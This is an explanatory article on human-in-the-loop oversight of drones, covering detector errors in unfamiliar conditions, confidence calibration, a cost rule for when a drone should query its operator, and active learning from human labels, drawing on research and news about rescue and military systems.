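# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of Drones: Accuracy, Edge Cases and Bias in Unfamiliar Conditions

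## What does a human overseer of a drone do?

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A person flies it remotely, software flies it, or the two share the work. Emergency services use drones to look for missing people and watch fires, and armed forces use them to find and strike targets. Many drones now depend on learned models, which are programs trained on example images to recognise things such as people or vehicles. These models perform less well on scenes that don't resemble their examples, which is a large part of why a drone still has an operator, the person who supervises one or more aircraft and can approve, correct or override what they do. "Human-in-the-loop oversight" is the broad name for this use of human judgement.

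A river search involves most of what a human overseer of drones does. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a scenario developed with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, for a system called DroneResponse. Several drones fly over a stretch of river that the firefighters have marked on a map. Each runs a recognition model on its own video. When the model's confidence in a sighting passes a set threshold, the drone raises an alert and starts to follow the target. An operator checks the picture and, if it shows the victim, tells the incident commander, who sends the boat. This was a design based on interviews, workshops and early field tests, so although it is a good guide to what a person can do during a search, it is not evidence of how well people do it.

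### Where the errors come from

Problems can start with the sensors. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) adds glare, muddy water, smoke, rain, low light and other disturbances to search photographs taken in calm daylight, because real searches tend to begin after a flood or a storm, or at night. Positioning can also fail. In a canyon with weak satellite signals, two drones may report a victim at slightly different coordinates, and someone has to work out whether one or two people are in the water.

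The recognition model takes an image and outputs boxes, each with a score. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports that a person covers only a few pixels from 100 metres or more. The onboard computer is also small and draws its power from the flight battery. Using a model small enough for such a computer can greatly reduce the share of people detected. On thermal images from recordings outside the training set, a standard detector found 54.5% of people, while a much smaller network that needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic found 10.4%.

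The next component is the flight controller, the software that keeps the aircraft steady and turns a route into motor commands. It can apply a sensible rule at the wrong time. For example, many drones automatically fly home when the battery runs low, even if no other drone has found the sailor overboard. In a scenario that Agrawal and colleagues discussed with the US Navy, a drone that can float would instead stay, land on the water and serve as a beacon.

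The drone sends alerts to the operator over a radio link, and the operator sends commands back over the same link. On a small drone, the link may carry only a fraction of one video stream, and less when several aircraft share it. If it drops out, the operator cannot respond to alerts or intervene. Operators also misread blurred pictures, overlook alerts, and show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

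### In, on and out of the loop

A drone with a human in the loop waits for a person's decision before it acts. A drone with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A drone with the human out of the loop acts by itself, and nobody can stop it.

In DroneResponse, the drone's level of autonomy determines which of the first two arrangements applies. At a low level, the drone requests confirmation of a sighting before it starts tracking, so if the human is slow to answer, it waits while the current carries the victim away. At a higher level, it starts tracking immediately and requests confirmation meanwhile, so if the answer is slow, it may spend a few minutes following a log it mistook for a victim.

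A single drone usually combines these arrangements. The human is out of the loop for stabilisation, because nobody approves each correction that keeps the aircraft level in a gust. The operator is on the loop for the search pattern, watching it and able to change it. The incident commander is in the loop for sending the boat, which leaves only when the commander says so. Whether a drone has a human in the loop therefore depends on which function is meant. *Principles into Practice* makes the same point about the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of the loop for the guidance to the target.

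The Pentagon uses different terms. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "human in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, and "human on the loop" is closest to its "operator-supervised" weapons. The hardware alone does not determine the category. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, its chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each engagement, which makes that operator a human in the loop.

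Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the loop terms for weapons. His office at the Pentagon rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force and never mentions a human in the loop. The White House has since ordered a review of that directive. He objects that the loop suggests continuous supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack once someone has fired them. That seems right for a missile nobody can recall. But a search drone stays in radio contact for most of its flight, and the terms are useful there, provided they refer to a specific function.

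A finer scheme comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work into four stages, each with its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Applied to the river search, the ends of the four scales look roughly like this:

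| Stage | Manual end | Automatic end |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The operator steers the drone and its camera | The drone flies a search pattern and films |
| Analysing information | The operator watches the raw video | The model marks possible victims |
| Choosing an action | The operator decides whether to send a flotation device | Software compares the boat's arrival time with the delivery time and chooses |
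| Carrying it out | The operator flies a second drone to the victim | The second drone flies there and delivers the device |

A fire service can set each row separately. It might automate the analysis but keep the choice of action manual, since a firefighter can tell from the video that the victim is unconscious, or is sitting safely on a rock, and the arrival times don't show this. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. Judging the pictures a model has picked out is a different job from scanning video, and an operator can fail at it in different ways.

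### Four points in one search

Human oversight starts months before the flight, when people label training images by drawing a box round every person in them. One thermal collection that Venkat and Anjali used holds 12,312 labelled people in 2,898 frames. Two other standard collections are HERIDAL, which contains high-altitude photographs of wilderness, and SARD, which contains drone video of actors playing injured or lost people. Both were shot in calm, clear conditions, so labelling them, however carefully, can't teach a model what a person looks like in a flooded river at dusk.

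During the flight, the operator answers the drone's queries. The drone sends a picture, and the operator confirms the sighting, rejects it, or has the drone take more pictures from other heights and angles. In DroneResponse, the answer also goes to all the other drones. When a drone should ask depends on its confidence and on calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. Rescuers in the Italian Alps divided the work in the same way, but at a slower pace. Gupta reports in *How artificial intelligence helped locate a missing Italian climber* that in July 2025 they ran more than 2,600 drone photographs through software that flagged dozens of oddities. People assessed some of them, and a drone went back to look at a red object. It was the helmet of a surgeon missing since the previous September, and his body lay nearby.

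An operator can also intervene without being asked. The mildest intervention is to supply information. For example, firefighters know that victims get caught in "strainers", obstructions that trap whatever the current carries. Once they mark these on the map, the drones can search them first, flying lower and more slowly. A stronger intervention is a direct command, such as to fly to a place mentioned on social media. The operator can also change a drone's permissions, for instance by no longer letting it track without confirmation in weather unlike any the model was trained on. The strongest intervention is a takeover, in which the operator replaces the drone's actions with their own for a period.

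An overseer's override can fail because the system doesn't recognise the command. *A ROS2 based Human-In-the-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested mainly in simulation, that lets a rescuer redirect a drone by pointing left or right. It recognised gestures with 80% accuracy on recordings of real people. In simulated fog with 10 metres of visibility, accuracy dropped to 24% using the colour image alone, while depth data kept it at 77%.

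The last point comes after landing, when someone reviews the video, the alerts, the operator's answers and the overrides. The reviewer can label false alarms (alerts where no person was present) and look for misses (people who triggered no alert). Both can go into the training data for the next version of the model.

### This flight and the next model

These interventions can correct the current search and, separately, help improve the model for later flights. Suppose the model marks a floating log as a swimmer. When the operator rejects the sighting, the drone resumes its search within seconds and the boat stays where it is. But the model hasn't changed, so the next log may well set off the same alert. If a reviewer saves the frame with the right label and an engineer retrains the model on it, later flights may produce fewer such alerts, though this comes too late to help anyone in the water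 during the current search.

Some systems offer only one of the two. Pandey and colleagues describe an earlier wilderness-search drone whose crew transferred the video by hand after the flight and only then ran the detector. That record could be used for retraining, but nobody could act on a detection during the flight. The reverse happens when an operator corrects a drone during the flight but nobody saves the corrections. Agrawal and colleagues also allow for a middle course, in which feedback changes the drone's behaviour without retraining by adjusting a setting such as the confidence threshold.

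The two benefits need different tests. Measuring the first means comparing searches with and without the operator while keeping the model fixed. Measuring the second means comparing the old and new models, without an operator's help, on scenes that neither has trained on. Using new scenes matters a good deal. In an exploratory comparison by Venkat and Anjali, the same detector found 32.7% of people when training and test images came from shared recordings, and 12.3% when they came from separate ones. Retraining can also produce gains that don't extend to real conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained detectors further on artificially darkened photographs. The detectors then found another 6 to 19 people in every hundred at a darker level absent from that training, but the gain did not carry over to real night images.

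### Counting the errors

Two ratios summarise false alarms and misses. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model detects:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all real objects

In a hypothetical rehearsal with ten volunteers in the river, the model raises 20 alerts, of which 8 each show a different volunteer and 12 show logs and buoys. Precision is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. Recall is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, because the model misses two volunteers. On a real search with one victim and the same 12 false alarms, the same model's precision would be at most 1 ÷ 13, or about 8%. Precision is low when targets are rare, so operators should expect to reject most alerts.

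Suppose the operator answers all 20 alerts in the rehearsal correctly. They reject the 12 false alarms, so every sighting that reaches the boat crew is real. Recall is still 80%, because the drone sent no alert for the two volunteers it missed. Answering alerts can raise precision but not recall, and wrongly rejecting a real sighting lowers recall.

One way round this is to lower the confidence threshold, so that the model reports weaker candidates and the operator sorts them. The exchange rate is poor. At mountain locations new to it, the standard detector that Venkat and Anjali tested had a recall of 45.1% with 0.87 false detections per frame. A looser threshold raised recall to 53.1% and false detections to 1.68 per frame. The stricter setting was supposed to give 0.5. Across their runs, thresholds chosen at one location produced 1.7 to 3.4 times the intended rate at others, so an agency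 that plans an operator's workload from test figures may plan for far too little. (One log in fifty successive frames counts fifty times here, so the number of separate alerts would be lower.)

Misses are the harder problem because they produce no alert. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened their photographs to about the level of dim dusk, recall fell to zero for all three detectors they tested. Recall was nearly as low on real night images from drones, with 2 of 759 people found. They observe that a frame with no detections looks the same whether the water is empty or the model has failed. An operator who waits for queries in such low light will receive almost none, and may report the river clear.

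Dusk is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Good test scores are weak evidence that a model will work under such a shift. Venkat and Anjali describe a detector that had 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on the HERIDAL dataset. Manzini and Murphy ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad, and it produced no useful leads. It missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

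An edge case is narrower than distribution shift. It is a rare or unusual situation that the training data covered poorly or not at all. One test case in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025) is a search for a teenage boy on the Rock River in Illinois, where the clue is a red hat floating in the water. A model that only detects people has no category for a hat, but any firefighter who has read the boy's description would turn the boat round. An operator can deal with an edge case one picture at a time. Distribution shift affects the whole flight, so the sensible response is to take away permissions, watch the raw video, or send people to search on foot.

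Bias is systematic error, including a consistently higher error rate for some groups, places or conditions than for others. In footage that Venkat and Anjali shot from 117 metres, the standard detector ranked a walking person among its 16 strongest candidates in up to 92% of frames. For a person who kept still in earth-coloured clothes, it did so in 0 to 7.5% of frames, depending on the clip. The footage covers one site and very few people, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. But somebody lying motionless on a muddy bank is exactly who river searchers need to find, and a second pass with the same model is likely to miss them again.

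## How does a drone know when to ask a person?

A drone can ask for help at the right moment only if something on board measures how likely its model is to be wrong. The obvious measure is the confidence score the model already produces for every detection, but these scores tend to be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when they are most needed.

### How conditions degrade aerial detectors

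Many detectors are first trained on photographs taken from the ground, and they are much less accurate on aerial images. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that one standard detector's accuracy fell by 50% on VisDrone, a large collection of drone images, compared with two collections of ground-level photographs. Another detector's accuracy fell by 30% on a collection of aerial images in which people appear very small. The collections differ in more than camera height, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the aerial view reduces accuracy.

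*Diminishing Domain Bias by Leveraging Domain Labels in Object Detection on UAVs* (Kiefer, Messmer and Zell, 2021) reports detection performance separately by altitude and by camera angle. It uses average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. On UAVDT, a collection of traffic images, a vehicle detector scored 61.9 below about 30 metres and 24.1 above about 80 metres. It scored 59.1 with the camera at a slant and 28.9 with the camera pointing almost straight down.

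The fall reflects scarce training data as well as height. Only about 1% of the training data came from high altitude, and none of it showed vehicles from high up and straight above. On VisDrone, where high views are less scarce, the drop with altitude was smaller, from 49.1 to 36.0. To improve the scores, Kiefer and colleagues trained separate final layers for each altitude band or camera angle and used the drone's sensors to select between them. This raised the straight-down score from 28.9 to 33.6, but the high-altitude score stayed at 24.1 because there were almost no high-altitude images to learn from. A drone can use its altimeter to detect an unfamiliar altitude, but that doesn't make up for the missing training images, so this is a good time to ask a person.

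Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors on search photographs to which they had added weather and similar disturbances. The table gives the recall of one detector, YOLOv11, at the harshest setting of each disturbance. The HERIDAL photographs were taken from high altitude, and the SARD photographs from lower down.

| Simulated condition | Recall on HERIDAL | Recall on SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 89.1% |
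| Sun glare on water | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| Smoke | 40.7% | 39.1% |
| Muddy water | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| Airborne dust | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Rain | 5.6% | 85.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.3% | 47.8% |

The simulated smears grew with the size of the image, reaching 100 pixels on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, although people were about the same size in pixels in both. The rain and blur rows therefore don't show that high-altitude searches are affected more.

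The table shows only a mild effect from glare, but glare also causes false alarms. For another of the detectors, it raised false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655 and cut precision from 96.7% to 51.3%. A drone that asks about every detection would therefore send its operator too many questions in glare and very few in dust, although dust hides far more people.

Accuracy figures from the field are harder to find. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven, a Pentagon targeting system that uses drone and satellite images, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. It took these figures second-hand from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

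Terrain makes detection harder mainly by hiding people. For *NOMAD*, Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) filmed 100 actors walking, lying down and hiding at distances of 10 to 90 metres. Annotators labelled each of 42,825 frames with the share of the body in view, in ten bands, so developers can measure how quickly a detector fails as cover gets thicker. Detection seems to be very hard in forest. Venkat and Anjali cite a police search filmed from about 300 metres over woodland, where software that flags anything unusual had a precision below 3.5%, so an operator would have had to reject more than 96 of every 100 alerts. A model trained to recognise people failed on the same images.

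A drone shouldn't ask a person every time conditions look difficult to a human, though. The detector that found only 2 of 759 people in dark VisDrone images had trained on SARD, which contains no dark scenes. Kiefer and colleagues trained a detector on VisDrone itself, which includes night scenes, and it scored slightly higher at night (52.0) than by day (48.5). The comparison is imperfect because the detectors differed and Vinaykumar and Kamasani picked out the 300 darkest images. But it suggests that darkness matters less than whether the model has trained on dark scenes.

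### A rule for asking

Suppose a drone has a possible sighting and can either act on its model's answer or ask the operator. Let p be the chance that the model is wrong and h the chance that the operator is wrong. Let C be the loss from an error and A the loss from asking, which covers the operator's attention and the time spent waiting.

If the drone acts alone, the expected cost is p × C. If it asks, it pays A for certain, and the person may still make a mistake, so the expected cost is A + h × C. The drone should ask when

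p × C > A + h × C

or, after dividing by C, when

p > h + A ÷ C

With C = 100, A = 5 and h = 0.1, the drone should ask whenever p is above 0.15. If the operator is busy with other drones and A rises to 30, it should ask only when p is above 0.40. A drone with a 30% chance of error should then act by itself, even though the operator would be right more often. If A reaches 90, the drone should never ask, because asking is no better than acting alone even when the drone is certain to be wrong.

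h has to be estimated from the kind of pictures the drone would send to the operator. Most of these are hard to interpret, and fog that makes a model less accurate also blurs the image for the operator. If h is 0.4 in fog, the threshold with A = 5 rises to 0.45, and it may be better for the drone to fly lower and take another picture before asking.

Rare targets are another case where a general figure for h gives the wrong answer. Suppose that 2% of the faint candidates at some low score are people, and that the drone flies past all of them unless it asks. Its chance of error on each is 0.02. Suppose also that the loss from leaving a victim behind is 1,000, and that the operator overlooks one victim in ten and never mistakes a log for a person. The operator's chance of error on these candidates is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002, so the threshold is 0.002 + 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.007. Because 0.02 is above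 this threshold, the drone should ask, even though its model is 98% likely to be right. If the fire service had used the general figure of 0.1, the threshold would have been 0.105, and the drone would have flown on without asking.

### Confident and wrong

An easy way to estimate p for the rule is to subtract the model's confidence from 1. This works only if the model is well calibrated, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

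In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described an experimental target recognition program that was far too confident on unfamiliar data. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in slanted views from one sensor. It then had to find several missiles in views from almost straight above, taken by a different sensor. Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent" and its confidence at 90%. He blamed the training data.

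This is good evidence of what Simpson said, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried the story in its news round-up that December. It is weaker evidence for the figures, which come from one official's spoken remarks. Defense One cites no written results and does not report that either sensor was on a drone. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which goes further than the original account of a test. The case is best used to illustrate how a confident error arises. It is relevant to drones because their view can also change from slanted to vertical.

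Under this rule, the drone doesn't ask, because the model's stated chance of error is 0.10, below the threshold of 0.15. Its real chance of error is 0.75, so acting alone leads to an average loss of 75 per decision, compared with 15 for asking. Even if the query itself added no loss, the threshold would be 0.10, which the stated chance of error doesn't exceed, so the drone still wouldn't ask.

A model can also overestimate its chance of error. If the estimate is 30% when the true chance is 5%, the drone asks a person, at a penalty of 15, when acting alone would have carried an expected penalty of 5. The query also takes up attention that another drone may need.

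### Ways to detect an unreliable model

Engineers can correct the confidence scores before the flight. They run the model on labelled images that it didn't train on, group the detections by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that were right. If detections with scores near 90% are right only 70% of the time, the engineers rescale the scores. A common technique, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The engineers choose the number that makes the probabilities best fit the labelled images.

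This is worth doing, but it won't catch a confident error in new conditions. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that neural networks can be accurate but poorly calibrated, and that their confidence can become less trustworthy under distribution shift even when ordinary test results look good. If Simpson's colleagues had rescaled the scores on slanted views, they still wouldn't have known whether the scores were reliable on vertical ones.

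Conformal prediction also starts from the model's scores, but it produces a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose engineers want the set to include the truth 90% of the time, and they have 99 labelled pictures that the model did not train on. For each picture, they note the probability that the model gave to the correct label. They then find the cutoff that 90 of the 99 probabilities meet or exceed, say 0.15. During the flight, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If a picture gets 0.7 for "person" and 0.3 for "log", the set contains both labels, and the drone asks. If it gets 0.05 for "person" and 0.95 for "log", the set contains only "log", and the drone flies on.

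Conformal prediction guarantees mathematically that, over many pictures, the set will include the correct label at least 90% of the time, provided the pictures from the flight resemble the labelled ones. The guarantee doesn't hold for each individual picture, and it lapses under distribution shift. If the model gives a real victim a probability of 0.05, the set contains only "log", so the method misses confident errors too.

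An ensemble can catch some confident mistakes. Engineers train several models from different random starting points and run them all on the same picture. If the models disagree, the drone asks a person, however confident each model is. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with only one model. The software runs the model many times on the same picture, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Both methods require much more computation in flight, since ten runs take about ten times the arithmetic of one.

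Both are weak because models with the same training data can make the same mistake. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's mildest low-light setting on HERIDAL, one detector found 45.1% of people, another 4.7% and the third none, so comparing the three would have revealed a problem. At the level of dim dusk, all three found nobody, so an ensemble of them would have marked every frame as empty without any disagreement.

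Another approach, learning to defer, trains an extra component to choose between the model and the person. Each training example contains the model's answer, a person's answer and the truth. If the examples show that the model often mistakes sunlit rocks for people with high confidence and operators rarely do, the component can learn to send pictures of sunlit rocks to the operator regardless of the model's confidence score. In effect, it estimates p and h together, as the rule for asking requires. It can catch confident errors of the kinds that appear in its training examples, but it has no basis for choosing in conditions where nobody has collected answers, and what it learned from one operator may not apply to another.

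The remaining approach measures how far the scene is from the training data, without using the model's answer. Some measurements are simple, such as light level, altitude and camera angle. For less obvious differences, software can take the list of numbers the network uses internally to represent an image and measure its distance from those of the nearest training images. Engineers might set the alarm at a distance that only 5% of ordinary test images exceed. This approach can catch a confident error in new conditions, and in Simpson's example checking the viewing angle would have been enough. It also works when the model detects nothing. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend checking the light during the flight for this reason, and a sensor on the aircraft can do it cheaply.

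However, an unfamiliar scene doesn't always cause errors. On SARD, heavy simulated rain lowered YOLOv11's recall by less than four points, so a drone that asked for help whenever it rained would ask many unnecessary questions. A drone could also measure the wrong feature. The harshest smoke and dust settings reduced image contrast almost equally, so a contrast check would have treated them alike, yet on SARD the detector found 39.1% of people in smoke and 5.8% in dust. The model can also fail in a familiar scene, for example when someone in brown clothes lies on brown mud on a clear day.

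For a drone entering new conditions, the distance check still seems the most important of these methods, because it doesn't depend on the model's scores or on a record of past mistakes. Pairing it with an ensemble or dropout makes sense, because they can pick out doubtful answers in scenes that look ordinary.

### Lowering autonomy in DroneResponse

Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, proposed a pairing of this kind for DroneResponse, the river-search system. The operator is normally on the loop, but when the drone's vision becomes unreliable, the drone temporarily lowers its own autonomy and puts the operator in the loop.

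The system would judge reliability in two ways. It would run the vision model repeatedly with dropout and also allow for known camera noise, such as glare and vibration. The result is a running estimate of uncertainty, smoothed so that a brief flicker doesn't trigger a query. Software then sorts the video into three confidence bands:

- **Confident:** nobody needs to intervene.
- **Uncertain:** the operator may need to intervene.
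- **No confidence:** the operator must intervene.

Separately, classifiers would tag the scene's weather, light and terrain, and the system would compare these tags with those of the training images. If the uncertainty were too high, or the training images didn't cover the scene well enough, the system would declare a loss of reliability.

The drone's next step also depends on the confidence score of the sighting. If the score is above a detection threshold and the drone's vision is reliable, the drone starts tracking and notifies the operator. If the score is above the threshold but the vision is unreliable, the drone sends a high-priority alert and requests permission to track. If the score is somewhat below the threshold, the drone sends a low-priority alert and carries on with its task.

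In the paper's example, a drone over a snowy river detects a possible victim with a score of 0.43, above the 0.4 threshold for tracking. But its training images contain too little snow, so it asks a person before it starts tracking.

A fire service could adjust the bands to the number of queries its staff can handle. If several drones raised alerts at once, the system would rank the alerts, and the drones with lower-ranked alerts would act on their best estimate until the operator got to them. This has the same effect as raising A in the rule for asking.

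The three responses all start with a sighting, so none of them would apply on a dark river where the model detects nobody. The comparison with the training images could cover this gap because it needs no sighting, but it would have to raise an alert of its own.

Abraham and colleagues had built the weather classifier and the software that labels parts of the river. They left the full implementation, and experiments to set the thresholds, for future work. Their proposal clearly specifies when the drone should ask a person, but gives no evidence that asking at those moments improves a search.

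### Doubt about the flight path

A drone can also need help with flying. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) studied this entirely in simulation, using an obstacle-avoidance module for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. A search program moved, turned and resized boxes in the drone's way to make flights difficult. Three of the researchers then labelled 731 flights by eye. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path that risked a collision. They called a flight uncertain if the drone moved erratically, for example by turning back and forth in front of a gap.

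Their monitor applies a version of the distance check to movement. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. The network trained on five-second stretches of heading angles from normal flight. It rebuilds normal movement well but erratic movement badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the rebuilding error is large over several successive stretches.

The monitor recognised uncertain behaviour well, with a precision of 90% on one set of test flights and 96% on the other, and a recall of 84% and 93%. It predicted unsafe flight much less well, with a precision of 43% and 74% and a recall of 52% and 87%. Many drones hesitated and then found a safe way through. The path planner also made confident errors, with 11% to 36% of the unsafe flights, depending on the test set, showing no clear uncertainty beforehand.

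An alarm can be worth a query even when most alarms are false. In that test set, the monitor raised an alarm on 30 flights, of which 13 were unsafe, so its precision was 43% and p after an alarm is 0.43. Under the earlier assumptions, this is well above the threshold of 0.15 for an operator with time to spare and just above the threshold of 0.40 for a busy one.

The flights without an alarm are more worrying. Of these 159 flights, 12 were unsafe, so p is about 0.08. Under the rule, the drone would not ask a person, yet those 12 were almost half of the 25 unsafe flights in the set. The researchers designed the obstacles to cause trouble, so none of these rates would apply directly to ordinary flying.

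On average, the first alarm came 42 to 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle. That would usually give a person enough time to look at the video and respond.

### Query rules without a person

Two studies from 2026 tested parts of a query rule on real recordings, though neither had a person answering queries. In the first, by Venkat and Anjali, the drone's detector picks its 16 highest-scoring candidates in each frame and sends the image crops to a second model on the ground, which scores them again. At mountain locations that were new to both models, this raised recall from 44.9% to 53.7%. The gain came from people the detector had scored too low to report, so reviewing only its alerts would have missed them.

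The effect on false detections was unclear, since they fell at only 6 of the 15 locations. The crops took up 154 kilobytes per frame, which a radio link might be able to carry. But a person could not keep up with the ground model's work, because at one frame per second they would have to judge 960 crops a minute. Any version with a human reviewer would need to be much more selective about which crops it sends.

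Ahmari and colleagues studied what happens to a drone's commands while it withholds an uncertain decision. They used indoor recordings of a drone and a ground vehicle, and added a gate to a model that predicts the relative heading between the two. A prediction becomes a command only if the other vehicle appears large enough in the image and recent predictions are steady. Otherwise, the previous command stays in effect.

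The gate did select more accurate predictions. When the researchers added the strongest noise to the vehicle's position in the image, the gate accepted only 1.6% of predictions. These had an average error of 0.44 degrees, compared with 0.75 degrees for all predictions. But the commands in force were off by 3.2 degrees on average, because the frozen command was usually out of date. The system would have been more accurate if it had accepted every prediction.

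A gentler fallback, which moves the command part of the way towards each doubtful prediction, reduced this problem considerably. On clean recordings, however, even this fallback was slightly less accurate than no gate, with an error of 0.100 degrees against 0.094.

A drone's problem remains unresolved while it waits for a person to answer, so the harm from waiting depends on what the drone does in the meantime. It can circle a red object on a mountainside for a few minutes and lose little besides battery power. If it is following a moving boat, holding the last heading for even a few seconds may do more harm than acting on a doubtful guess.

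## How do human labels improve what a drone recognises?

To do better on later flights, a drone's recognition model needs labelled examples from the conditions where it fails, but people have little time to label them. A single search can produce thousands of frames, most of them empty. *Active learning for object detection in high-resolution satellite images* (Goupilleau, Ceillier and Corbineau, 2021) notes that labelling defence images often takes military experts, who are rare and busy with operations. Active learning tries to make better use of people's labelling time by having an algorithm choose which examples they should label next. Engineers then retrain the model on those labels.

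### One cycle of active learning

The cycle starts with a detector that has trained on a small labelled set, and a large pool of images without labels. The detector runs on the whole pool, and software scores each image by how uncertain the detector is, using the same kinds of estimate that tell a drone when to ask a person. A common score is entropy. If the detector gives an object the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for the n classes it knows, the entropy is

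H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is zero when the detector puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MUS-CDB*, calculate it for every box their detector draws on an aerial image. Here are three hypothetical river images with one detection each, using logarithms to base 2:

| Image | Person | Log | Buoy | Entropy | Order for labelling |
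|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 1 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 2 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 3 |

A person would label image A first. Image C would come last even if the drone had mistaken a log for a person, because entropy, like the confidence score, does not reveal confident errors.

The next step is to choose a varied batch. If the drone hovered over the object in image A, the next fifty frames would have much the same entropy, and labelling all of them would improve the model little more than labelling one. In *Active Learning Meets Foundation Models*, Burges, Dias and colleagues (2025) therefore shortlist six times as many uncertain images as people will label, and keep the ones whose contents vary most. *Earth AI* (2025) describes a similar filter for finding objects in overhead images. Liang and colleagues also give a larger share of the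 batch to classes with few labels so far, because common objects would otherwise take up most of it.

People then draw a box round every object in the chosen images. Engineers add these images to the training set and retrain the detector, and the next cycle starts with the retrained detector's scores.

Before anyone uses the retrained detector, engineers should test it on new scenes. Ideally, the test set would be a random sample of fully labelled frames from flights left out of training.

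### Finding animals in Namibia

Some of the early work on drones came from wildlife surveys, where animals are so rare that people must look through hundreds of empty pictures to find one. In *Detecting Mammals in UAV Images* (2018), Kellenberger, Marcos and Tuia worked out how to train a detector on drone images that mostly contain no animals. In *Half a Percent of Labels is Enough* (2019), Kellenberger, Marcos and colleagues asked how little labelling a park would need to reuse such a detector on a new survey.

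Kellenberger and colleagues had two sets of images from Kuzikus, a private reserve of 103 square kilometres. The 2014 set had 654 images and 1,183 animals. The 2015 set had 3,254 images, of which only 111 showed animals, 646 in all. The cameras, weather, light and flying height also differed. Judging by the proportions they report, a detector trained on the 2014 images correctly detected about 500 animals in the main part of the 2015 set but also produced roughly 29,000 false alarms.

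Kellenberger and colleagues sent the annotator the detections that most resembled confirmed animals first, rather than following the usual rule of starting with the most uncertain ones. They did this because rangers mainly want to find the animals, and uncertain detections are mostly background. Their method trains a simple classifier on the 2014 images, where the right answers are known, to separate the detector's correct detections from its false alarms. It then matches the 2014 detections with similar ones from 2015 using optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible. Each 2015 detection takes its score from its 2014 partners, and the annotator sees the highest-scoring detections first.

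The annotator labels a whole patch of ground, about 60 metres square, around each detection. This is easier than judging an isolated crop, and because animals gather in herds, one detection can lead the annotator to several animals that the detector missed.

In each round, the annotator labelled 50 patches, and the detector retrained on all the 2015 labels so far. The first round found 122 of the 565 animals in the main part of the 2015 set. After five rounds, the annotator had labelled 250 of about 54,000 patches, just under half a percent, and the total found had reached 443 animals, or 78.4%. Choosing patches by uncertainty found fewer animals than choosing them at random. Taking the detector's most confident detections worked fairly well and reached about the same total one round later, so the elaborate matching saved labelling 50 patches. Updating the detector after each round also found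 many more animals than working through its original list, which is good evidence that the labels improved its detections elsewhere in the same survey.

The half a percent leaves out some of the labelling. Kellenberger and colleagues also used 413 fully labelled images from 2015 to tune their settings, which a park starting a new survey wouldn't have. The annotator was a program that looked up the right answer, so the results don't reflect human fatigue or mistakes such as labelling a bush as an antelope. The 78.4% is the share of animals that the detector and annotator found together. Kellenberger and colleagues give no final precision for the detector alone, and they note that after retraining it reported more candidates, including more false alarms, than the detectors trained with the other selection methods. The extra false alarms are fine if a person checks them, but they would be a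 problem in an automatic count.

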